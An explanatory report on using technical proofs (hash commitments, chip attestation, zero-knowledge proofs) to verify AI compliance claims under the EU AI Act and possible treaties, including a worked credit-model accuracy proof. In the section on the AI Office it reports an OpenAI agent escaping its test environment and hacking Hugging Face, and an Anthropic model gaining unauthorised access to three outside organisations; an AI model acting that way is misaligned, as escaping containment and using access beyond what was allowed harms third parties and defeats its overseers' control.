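# Regulatory Compliance as a Market for Verifiable AI Claims

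## The proposal and the terms it rests on

AI companies increasingly have to show regulators, government buyers, auditors and insurers how they trained a model, which tests it passed and how it runs once customers use it. They mostly do this on paper, through model descriptions, contract clauses and an auditor's yearly report. A small group of researchers and firms would like to replace some of that paper with technical proof, which an outsider can check without taking the company's word. Several also hope that if the duty to comply with ordinary rules creates paying customers for such proof, rival states might later use the same tools to check whether each is keeping an agreement to limit AI.

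### One claim and four kinds of evidence

A company can tell its customers that the model answering them is the one outside testers examined, but the customers cannot check this. A model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and the company can replace that file with another (such as a cheaper compressed version or a later one that nobody has tested) without any obvious change to the product. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), a profile of a start-up that sells a remedy, lists this kind of swap as one of two main gaps in today's AI assurance. The other is that a cloud invoice cannot show where a computation ran. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a similar case in which a lender must show an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model.

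In computer security terms, the company making the claim is the *prover* and whoever checks it is the *verifier*. The verifier might be a customer, a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government.

The simplest evidence is a signed declaration. It establishes who made the claim and when, so a court or regulator can hold someone responsible if the claim is false. Much of commerce relies on such declarations. But the verifier has only the signer's word about the model, and even an honest signer can be wrong, for example if engineers update the model after the compliance office signs.

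A tamper-evident log adds a record that nobody can alter without detection. It relies on *cryptographic commitments*, which Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe as short strings that commit someone to a piece of data without revealing it. In the simplest version, the company runs the model's weights through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches it. On the day of the test, the company publishes the string for the tested model. Each later entry in the log includes the hash of the previous entry, so editing any entry breaks the chain from that point on. However, the log does not verify that an entry is true when it is written, so a company can load one model and log the string of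 another.

With chip attestation, the processor produces the report instead of the company. This depends on *confidential computing*, in which software runs in a part of a processor that the machine's own operator cannot inspect or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a design for agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications. Before any evaluation starts, the processor hashes the program, the weights, the scoring rubric with its prompt template, and the security settings it has loaded. It then uses a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer to sign the result, a timestamp, and a one-time number that prevents anyone from replaying an old report. An independent verifier compares the signed report with a list of approved hashes, which the agency signed and placed in a public log when it adopted its policy. If they match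 and the approved hash is that of the tested model, the verifier has evidence that this particular machine loaded that model.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) goes further and proposes running the test itself inside the sealed area. One attestation ties the model's hash to the test and its result, and a later one ties the model and that result to a user's prompt and the answer. This gives the customer evidence about an individual answer, which no yearly audit report can offer. The customer must still trust the chip's design, its resistance to someone with physical access, and the manufacturer's care of the signing keys, since anyone who obtains a valid key can sign a false report.

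A *zero-knowledge proof* does without the chip maker. The prover convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers write the statement as *x*, the secret evidence for it as *w* (the "witness"), and fix in advance a relation *R* that says which evidence counts for which statement. For the swapped-model problem, *x* could consist of the published commitment, a prompt and an answer, while *w* is the weights. The pair (*x*, *w*) belongs to *R* if the weights hash to the commitment and running them on the prompt gives that answer. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper about gaps in the assumptions behind such certificates, gives the three guarantees that a proof system should offer:

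- An honest prover with valid evidence always convinces the verifier.
- A prover who convinces the verifier must actually possess valid evidence.
- The exchange leaks nothing to the verifier beyond the fact that such evidence exists.

The verifier still relies on the mathematics of the proof system, the code that implements it and whoever wrote down *R*. Someone must also have confirmed that the commitment matches the model that the testers examined. Each proof covers only one answer, so a company can prove the answers an auditor asks about and use a different model for everyone else, unless customers also receive and check proofs.

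Computing overhead is the larger obstacle at present. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models that companies rent out over the internet, reports that a system called zkLLM can prove correct output for models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per proof. Commercial users expect answers in seconds, often from far larger models. *Beyond Training* (2026) says the technique still needs research and development, and finds that none of the four vendors it examined sells it. It estimates that the overhead for the largest models is orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable.

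Other methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *From Models to Services* describes one, TOPLOC, in which the provider commits to hashes of the model's intermediate calculations. A verifier can then detect a changed model or prompt while tolerating small numerical differences between machines. In another method, which needs no cooperation from the provider, a customer sends the same prompts to the rented model and to a reference copy, then tests statistically whether the two sets of answers come from the same source. With about ten samples per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught tampering roughly three times in four. But the customer needs the reference weights, which companies with closed models do not release. Without them, the customer can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones to detect drift.

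### What none of the four would reveal

All of this evidence concerns a model that the company has chosen to put forward. None of it would expose a second model running on machines that the company never mentioned. *Completeness* is the property that a set of claims covers every relevant model, chip or training run, with none hidden. (Cryptographers use the same word for the first guarantee in the list above, which is a different matter.)

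*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework around this distinction. A verifier has to check that the *declared* uses of computing power follow the rules and that there are no *undeclared* uses. Ruling out undeclared uses requires accounting for all the work done in known data centres and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so even excellent proofs about declared models achieve little if nobody is looking for undeclared uses. Lucid Computing, the start-up profiled by Nexithon Technologies, keeps a registry of enrolled chips, and its researchers acknowledge that the system cannot find a cluster that was never enrolled.

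How much this matters depends on who is asking. A bank that rents a model cares about the model that scores its own borrowers and doesn't need to know what else the vendor runs. But a state that has agreed to stop certain kinds of training, on condition that its rival stops too, cares mainly about what else the rival is running.

### The argument in five premises

The case for compliance as a route to treaty verification runs as follows.

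1. **Rules require evidence about AI systems.** Laws, purchasing terms, audit standards or insurance policies oblige companies to establish particular facts about how they train and run their models.
2. **Some of that evidence can be technical proof.** At least a few of those facts are precise enough for a log, an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof to establish them. "The served model has this hash" is precise in that way, and "the company manages risk appropriately" is not.
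3. **Companies would pay for proof rather than paperwork.** Where a signature and a technical proof would both satisfy the rule, enough buyers would choose the proof, or the rule would leave them no choice.
4. **Their payments would buy strong tools.** The money would go into hard problems such as tamper-resistance and independent attack testing, and would not stop at the cheapest product that an inspector accepts.
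5. **Tools strong enough for compliance would serve between rival states.** A tool that satisfies a regulator would also satisfy a government that suspects its counterpart of cheating, perhaps after some extra work.

The conclusion needs all five premises, and each can fail separately. The law might demand plenty of evidence, but in a form that no proof can supply. Regulators might keep accepting signatures even when provable facts exist, so a company that buys proof would spend money its competitors save. Nexithon Technologies makes the related point that sellers have no reason to build proof into a product as long as the buyer bears the liability. A healthy market could also form around mediocre tools, which would satisfy the third premise but make the fourth false.

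The fifth premise depends on the *threat model*, the attackers and attacks a tool is designed to withstand. A compliance tool might have to stop a careless or mildly dishonest company, while a treaty tool might have to withstand an intelligence service that physically possesses the machines.

Even if every premise holds, the proposal would not by itself establish safety. A company could prove that it serves the tested model even if the test was poor. Baker and colleagues treat writing rules that achieve their purpose as a separate, unsolved problem.

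### Who has made the link

The phrase "verifiable claims" comes from Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by several dozen researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They meant statements that are precise enough to be false and that people can support or challenge with evidence. They deliberately set a looser standard than mathematical proof because they doubted that anyone could establish most interesting claims about AI with certainty. Their remedies included institutional measures such as outside audits, software such as audit trails, and hardware such as secure chips. They had several audiences in mind, such as a user with sensitive documents, a regulator investigating a crash, and a developer wondering whether competitors are cutting corners.

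An appendix to the report applies the idea to arms control, which Brundage and colleagues call a special case of regulation because no outside authority can force a state to comply. They expected verification there to be at least as difficult as in civilian settings, and perhaps more so. The common frame for companies and states is therefore six years old, but it did not include the economic argument. Their ten recommendations rely on developers, standards bodies, academics and public funders to do the work, and none relies on customers paying for it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) started from treaties and remarked that methods they had surveyed could also apply to the domestic regulation of companies.

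Ben Harack, a researcher affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the fullest statement of the link in *AI Verification* (2026). He notes that industry designed confidential computing for its own commercial purposes and that recent Nvidia chips already support it. He also cites a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without exposing the data. He argues that "a single verification stack" could show a company's compliance with corporate standards, domestic law and international agreements, which would lower the company's costs. In his view, users, the industry and leading states could start on this with existing technology, and he expects the usefulness of the tools to supply much of the incentive. The 2025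 report by Harack and colleagues had similarly suggested that companies operating in several jurisdictions might support open verification tools so that they could use one set of evidence in all of them.

Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but nobody designed it to resist the great powers, and he would not bet on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For state secrets, he proposes a stronger system in which the prover's hardware produces commitments to everything it computes. The prover would later hand over the underlying data in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. There, the commitments would confirm that the data is authentic, and the verifier's secret tests would run on it without either side seeing the other's material. This matters for the fifth premise because the system Harack would trust between rivals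 shares some parts with the stack companies can buy today, but it also needs a jointly guarded facility that an ordinary compliance customer has no obvious reason to pay for.

Lucid Computing is a small working example of the overlap. It sells receipts that record which model ran, on what machine and under which policy checks, and maps them to the EU AI Act and US export controls. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Lucid's research arm also runs a testbed where a government-funded team attacks the kinds of verification mechanisms an international agreement might use, and publishes the results, including failures.

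### Why anyone looks to a market

The simplest reason is that the dedicated field is tiny. Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026) that the world had spent less than £15 million, and possibly only £5 million to £10 million, on technical verification research aimed at international coordination. Milton counted fewer than a dozen projects and about 15 full-time engineers. These figures deserve some caution because a small field makes the case for a new British programme look stronger, and Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield engineering company in the field, and says openly that the piece argues for the company's own business.

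However, grant records indicate the same scale. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of hardware designs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. For 2025, they cite an announcement of a further $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms, not all of it for verification. They also explain why so few people work on the problem. Security engineers can normally trust someone, whether the chip designer, the manufacturer or the cloud provider. In the treaty case, a government may have directed all of them to deceive the verifier, and several security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said this differs from their usual threat models.

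Interest has since grown faster than staffing. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop in May 2026 on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to FAR.AI's recap, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), no single company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want neutral, government-backed checks that bind everyone at once. The signatories do not control their employers' budgets, though, and they look to governments for the effort.

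Commercial funding is easier to find. Lucid Computing closed a $13 million seed round in November 2026. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing to businesses that want to use AI on sensitive data, raised $24 million in a single round, according to *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation*, an announcement by its investor Intel Capital. That exceeds Milton's upper estimate of the treaty-oriented field's total spending to date, about $20 million at recent exchange rates. But OPAQUE's customers worry about leaked data and failed audits, and for them trusting the chip's manufacturer is usually an acceptable risk.

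## What evidence the EU AI Act asks companies to produce

The European Union's AI Act is the obvious place to test the first premise, that rules require evidence about AI systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act requires a lot of evidence, but nearly all of it consists of documents that a company writes about itself. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, no outsider has to read these documents before the product goes on sale. Outside checking is more likely for the few dozen companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, because the regulator has wide powers of access to them and has started asking questions.

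The Act's heaviest duties on ordinary products apply to *high-risk systems*, which are defined using two lists. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and identifying people by their faces. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, and AI used as a safety component in a product they cover can also count as high-risk, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

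### The evidence behind a high-risk system

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main technical duties, and Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces them as amended in 2026. Article 9, on risk management, requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has chosen in advance. The evidence is the provider's written record of this process and its test results. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges this.

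Article 10, on data governance, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider has to examine the data for bias and manage how staff collect, label and clean it. The evidence goes into the technical documentation, as datasheets that describe where the data came from and how the provider selected it, though Article 10 itself does not specify a document.

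That documentation is central to the scheme. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to complete it before sale, keep it up to date and write it so as to "demonstrate" compliance. The Commission's *Annex IV* sets the minimum contents, which include the system's version, its architecture, the hardware it should run on, its cybersecurity measures and a description of later changes. The file must also contain test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The Act therefore accepts a signed declaration of a model's test results. For the computing resources used in training, one of the quantities an international agreement might limit, Annex IV requires only a written description.

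Logging is the only duty here for which a machine produces the evidence. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that someone can later trace a dangerous situation or a substantial change to the system. For remote biometric identification systems, the log must cover at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. However, Article 12 does not require the log to be tamper-evident or a third party to hold a copy, so a provider could comply with a log that its own administrators can edit.

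Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider declares the accuracy level and metric in the instructions for use, but the customer has no means of checking them. The cybersecurity duty is more specific, and covers poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how the system behaves. However, it is designed for attacks on the provider, and a provider that quietly replaces its own tested model is not an unauthorised third party.

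Finally, Article 17 requires a quality management system, documented in written policies, procedures and instructions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, keeps this duty proportionate to the size of the company and lets small and medium-sized firms meet parts of it in simplified form. This evidence describes how an organisation works, so it is the kind furthest from anything a chip could attest.

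### Who reads the file before sale

*Conformity assessment* is how a provider shows that a system meets these requirements before selling it. The Act has two main versions. Under *internal control*, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. In the other version, a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by an EU state, carries out the assessment. Under *Annex VII* of the Act, the notified body approves the quality management system, monitors it afterwards and examines the technical documentation. It can also ask for more evidence or tests, which makes it the most plausible outside customer for technical proof in this part of the Act.

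Few providers of Annex III systems will have to deal with a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns seven of the annex's eight headings, including employment, education and credit, to internal control, which involves no notified body. The exception is biometrics, where a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that carry a legal presumption of compliance) or the Commission's substitute, common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, or to a public supervisor if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

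AI inside a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure in that product's safety law. Outside assessment is common for such products, but Regulation 2026/1744 clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law already allows assessment without a notified body, the manufacturer can still choose that option by applying harmonised standards that also cover all the AI requirements.

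| Type of AI | Assessment before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | Notified body, or the provider itself if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I, Section A) | Whatever the product's safety law requires | 2 August 2028 |
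| General-purpose models | None required, though the regulator may evaluate a model | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

A market for proof needs someone who wants the proof. Under internal control, the prover and the verifier are the same company, at least until a complaint or an accident brings in the authorities, so the company has little reason to buy cryptographic proof. Before that, the provider also decides alone whether a system on the Annex III list can stay out of the high-risk category because it poses no significant risk. The provider documents that assessment itself, registers the system in an EU database and shows the assessment to an authority if asked.

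Self-assessment doesn't remove outside checking entirely, because national authorities can inspect products after sale. But these authorities were slow to prepare. By March 2026, about seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report citing a European Parliament briefing.

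The number of outside verifiers could still grow, because Article 43 lets the Commission move any of the seven self-assessed headings to the notified-body procedure without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The Act also partly addresses the swapped-model problem by requiring a provider to repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. A company that assesses one version of a credit-scoring system and then sells a substantially different one without reassessing it is in breach, but the evidence of compliance is the company's own account of the changes it made.

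### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The Act treats general-purpose models separately, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them directly. Their providers must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

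Anyone can read the public summary, but readers cannot verify it against the training data, and the provider doesn't have to publish a cryptographic commitment that would let an inspector do so later. The duty to notify has the completeness problem described earlier, since it depends on the provider coming forward. The closest thing to a search for undeclared models may be the AI Office's confidential whistleblower channel, which relies on people to report what they know.

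Most of the companies concerned have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Code is legally weaker than a harmonised standard, although the Commission presents it as a comparable practical tool. Only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026. Signatories therefore still have to satisfy the AI Office, which prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

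Under Article 91, the Office can request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate the model. *Article 92* allows it to request access for this through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before enforcement began, specifies that access may extend to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and may include inspecting and changing the system's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, taking into account any contracts they have had with AI providers in the previous 12 months.

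Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful to a verifier who is not allowed to see the secret, but the Commission is allowed to see it. An inspector who can load the weights and run the tests has less need for a mathematical guarantee that someone else ran them correctly. However, access to a model on a given day does not establish that the same model served customers the day before. Attestations or commitments could provide that evidence. Providers might also prefer a sealed test to giving outside experts their weights, even though the regulation requires those experts to keep secure systems and preserve confidentiality.

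Under one clause, the Commission may order a provider to disable logging that would record what the inspectors do. This is sensible, because a provider that can watch the tests can prepare for them, but it could complicate any tool based on continuous logs. A log designed to show an unbroken history of a model's use would have a gap during the inspection, and its designers would need a way to show that the gap was authorised.

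The AI Office has used the first of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that they went to more than 30 providers. One set of requests concerned the security and risks of the most advanced models, and the other concerned copyright and transparency. The second set went especially to companies that had stayed out of the voluntary dialogues or had not published a training summary.

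The AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, connects the requests with two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

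This is the best evidence so far that a regulator will refuse to accept whatever a company chooses to disclose. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. Still, the accounts of these requests mention demands for more documents and fuller answers, but not for attestations or other evidence the AI Office could check without relying on the company.

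### Can a general duty become a required proof?

The Act does not require providers to hash their weights, attest their chips or produce zero-knowledge proofs. This is a serious objection to the market theory, because if companies can meet every duty with written documents, the Act creates demand for lawyers, consultants and document software, and the makers of verification tools must rely on buyers who want more than the law requires.

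EU product law leaves technical detail to standards. The Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for a given duty. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet that duty, which is called the presumption of conformity. If a standard on logging required tamper-evident logs, Article 12 would still require only "automatic recording of events", but a provider that wanted the presumption would have to build or buy a tamper-evident log.

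The standard would remain voluntary, because a provider can instead describe its own solution in the technical file. But the presumption of conformity matters a good deal to some companies. It lets a biometrics provider avoid the notified body, and some product manufacturers need it to keep their option of forgoing outside assessment. The standards that might one day require stronger evidence would therefore also let some of the companies that follow them sell their products without first showing that evidence to an outsider.

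Progress on the standards has been poor. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then the Commission's new one of August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, one harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and the rest were still in development. That standard covers quality management, the duty least suited to technical proof. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, although the AI Office is already enforcing the rules for them.

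The Commission can also add detail without standards, by amending Annex IV, which sets out what the technical file must contain, "in light of technical progress". For example, it could require a hash of the tested model, which would cost a provider almost nothing. Regulation 2026/1744 creates a more targeted route by giving the AI Office direct supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. If the Office investigates such a system, the company can offer commitments to fix the problem, and the Office can make them legally binding. A company could offer attested logs to end a case, and a published decision accepting them would give competitors some idea of what the Office accepts.

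There is a precedent in another part of the Act, where a loosely worded duty has led in practice to evidence that outsiders can check by machine. Since August 2026, companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output in a machine-readable form, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. The binding clause does not specify a technique, although one of the Act's introductory recitals lists cryptographic methods among the options. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations signed a code of practice on the subject. One signatory, OpenAI, uses an invisible watermark together with Content Credentials, a format that attaches cryptographically signed information about a file's origin. But such a mark only helps to show where content came from, and a company can apply it without revealing anything about how it trained the model or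 which tests the model passed.

In 2026, the EU generally moved towards lighter evidence requirements. Besides the simplified forms for smaller firms, Regulation 2026/1744 removed the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring products after sale and provided for guidance and a voluntary template instead. Legislators who wanted to reduce paperwork might welcome automated proof if it cost less than the paperwork it replaced, but they seem unlikely to require both.

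### What the delay does to a market

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Sources disagree about when the EU adopted this change. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline. The Parliament's research briefing instead gives 29 May as the adoption date. Parliament's vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

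According to the regulation, the delay was due to late standards and late national authorities, which were expected to raise the cost of complying. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

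A moving deadline is expensive for a company that builds compliance tools. A start-up that hired engineers in 2025 to serve lenders and recruiters from August 2026 now has to pay those engineers for another 16 months before the law obliges any of those customers to act. It also cannot safely finish the product, because most of the standards that would define acceptable evidence do not exist yet. The EU has already postponed the rules once because standards were missing, so some customers will reasonably wait to see whether it does so again. The delay does give toolmakers time to get technical evidence into the standards before they are final.

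The Act's treatment of older systems may matter more than its dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change as little as they can. That would reduce the initial number of customers for verification, although AI products change often enough that many will probably lose the exemption within a few years.

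The timetable for general-purpose models did not change, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Any demand the Act creates before the end of 2027 is therefore likely to come mainly from a few dozen model companies, which answer to one regulator and can afford to pay.

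### Fines and official cost estimates

A breach of the high-risk duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €35 million or 7% for practices the Act bans, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. For smaller companies, the lower of the two figures applies. Providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3%, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), and the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

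Where the AI Office supervises a system directly, it can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. It can also recover its enforcement costs, including technical resources, from a company that has broken the rules. If the Office bought verification tools for an investigation, the company at fault could have to pay for them.

These fines would justify spending heavily on proof if companies thought that false or careless documentation would be discovered. Under self-assessment, many may think it won't be. The maximum fine is also lower for misleading information, so a false test report carries a smaller maximum fine than the defect it conceals, although a company caught with both could face the larger one.

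The Commission's estimates of compliance costs are much lower. Its 2021 proposal for the Act estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, with verification adding another €3,000 to €7,500. These figures are old and describe an average product, whereas a large bank's credit model could cost far more to document. Regulation 2026/1744 refers to a compliance burden "heavier than expected" but gives no new estimate per system. Even if verification costs several times the original figure, a toolmaker selling to ordinary high-risk providers would be competing for at most tens of thousands of euros per system, and the provider could spend the same money on a consultant to prepare the file.

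## Turning a legal duty into a statement that can be proved

The AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which nobody can prove as worded. A proof needs a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model judged at least 700 of these 1,000 past borrowers correctly". The second premise, that technical proof can supply some of the evidence regulators want, therefore depends on turning the legal wording into such a statement without losing the purpose of the rule. This is possible for accuracy, and tools to prove the result exist, but several related duties are much harder.

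Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with its own model, and an auditor wants to know whether the model meets an accuracy threshold. The bank doesn't want to hand over the model because competitors could copy it and applicants could learn to game it. The bank also has to protect its customers' records.

Before anyone can write a cryptographic proof of compliance, someone has to choose the measure, the threshold and the test records. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) work through an example in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, using a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. They set the accuracy threshold at 70%, and their model reached 79.5%. They also report that the smaller of the two outcome groups is 0.429 times the size of the larger, so the larger group makes up about 70% of the data. A program that predicted the more common outcome for every applicant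 would be right about 70% of the time. If a bank used this threshold, even a flawless proof that its model had reached it would establish very little about the model.

### How the bank would prove its accuracy

The bank first hashes its model and sends the auditor the resulting commitment, *c*ₘ. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* proposes an auditing framework, ZKMLOps, in which this commitment covers the weights, the compiled computation and any tables the proof will use. So if the bank retrains or recompiles the model, the old proofs no longer apply.

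The bank also commits to the test records. It hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, *c*ₜ, remains. Credit records are fairly easy to guess, since someone could hash every plausible combination of age, income and loan size until one matched. The bank should therefore attach a long random number to each record before hashing it.

The order of these steps matters because a bank that sees the test data before it commits to a model can train the model on the answers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the auditor first choose the measure and the acceptable range. The company then commits to its model, and the auditor chooses the test data only after that. Both sides see the data in this protocol. If the data were private customer records, the bank could instead commit to a large pool of past loans, and the auditor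 would pick 1,000 of them at random after receiving the model commitment.

A valid proof does not show that the records are true. If the bank had listed defaulted loans as repaid, it could produce a valid proof of a false accuracy figure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a system can confirm which source data came from, but not that the source is right. Someone still has to compare a sample of the records with the bank's loan accounts, which is ordinary audit work.

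Next, the bank writes the check as a computation. Let *f*(*a*ᵢ) be the model's prediction for applicant *i* and *y*ᵢ what that borrower actually did. The public statement *x* consists of the two commitments, the number of records (1,000) and the threshold (0.70). The secret evidence *w* consists of the weights, the records and the random numbers. The pair (*x*, *w*) is valid if three things hold:

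- The weights hash to *c*ₘ.
- The records, with their random numbers, hash to *c*ₜ.
- *f*(*a*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for at least 0.70 × 1,000 = 700 of the records.

Software then rewrites this as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with every result reduced modulo a large prime. Most of a neural network already consists of additions and multiplications. For the remaining functions, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of permitted pairs. Rounding the weights to whole numbers can introduce a relative error of up to about 0.001, according to *Show Me You Comply*. That could change the decision for an applicant at the cut-off, so the auditor needs to know that the proof covers the rounded model and that the bank may be using the unrounded one.

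The bank now generates the proof and sends it to the auditor with a verification key and the public values. If the auditor's software accepts the proof, the auditor knows that the committed model got at least 700 of the committed records right, but not which ones or the exact score. The proof is only one item in the audit file. *Show Me You Comply* leaves the auditor to check three other things before issuing any certificate: where the test data came from, whether the proved statement matches the legal requirement, and whether the bank actually uses this model.

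### What the proofs cost

ZKMLOps is mostly infrastructure for running proof systems. It runs the set-up, key exchange, proof and verification in order, stores the files each step needs, and lets a company swap one proof system for another. Tests ran on an Apple workstation with 48 GB of memory, using two proof systems, ezkl and snarkjs.

| Model | Parameters | Proof system | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
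|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on income data | 110 | ezkl | 0.61 s | 0.16 s | 33.2 KB |
| Logistic regression on income data | 110 | snarkjs | 0.41 s | 0.33 s | 20.7 KB |
| Small neural network on the German credit data | 7,800 | ezkl | 0.74 s | 0.15 s | 20.8 KB |
| MobileNet-v2, an image model, in five sizes | 415,000 to 3.5 million | ezkl | 7.7 to 7.9 s | – | – |

The credit network produces a score in about seven millionths of a second without a proof. Proving the score takes roughly 100,000 times as long, but still less than a second because the model is so small. The framework added about half a second of overhead per audit, which matters less as models grow. The image-model times are nearly identical because ezkl padded all five versions to the same size. However, each time comes from a single run, and the largest version needs about thirty times as many multiplications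 as the smallest, so extrapolating from these times would be unwise.

Each of these proofs covers one output, but the bank has to prove its accuracy over a whole test set, and the study did not measure proofs of that kind. As a rough illustration, proving 1,000 credit scores one at a time would take about 12 minutes at the neural network's speed and produce 21 MB of proofs, which the auditor could check in two and a half minutes. The bank would also need to prove how many answers were correct, unless it was willing to show the auditor every score.

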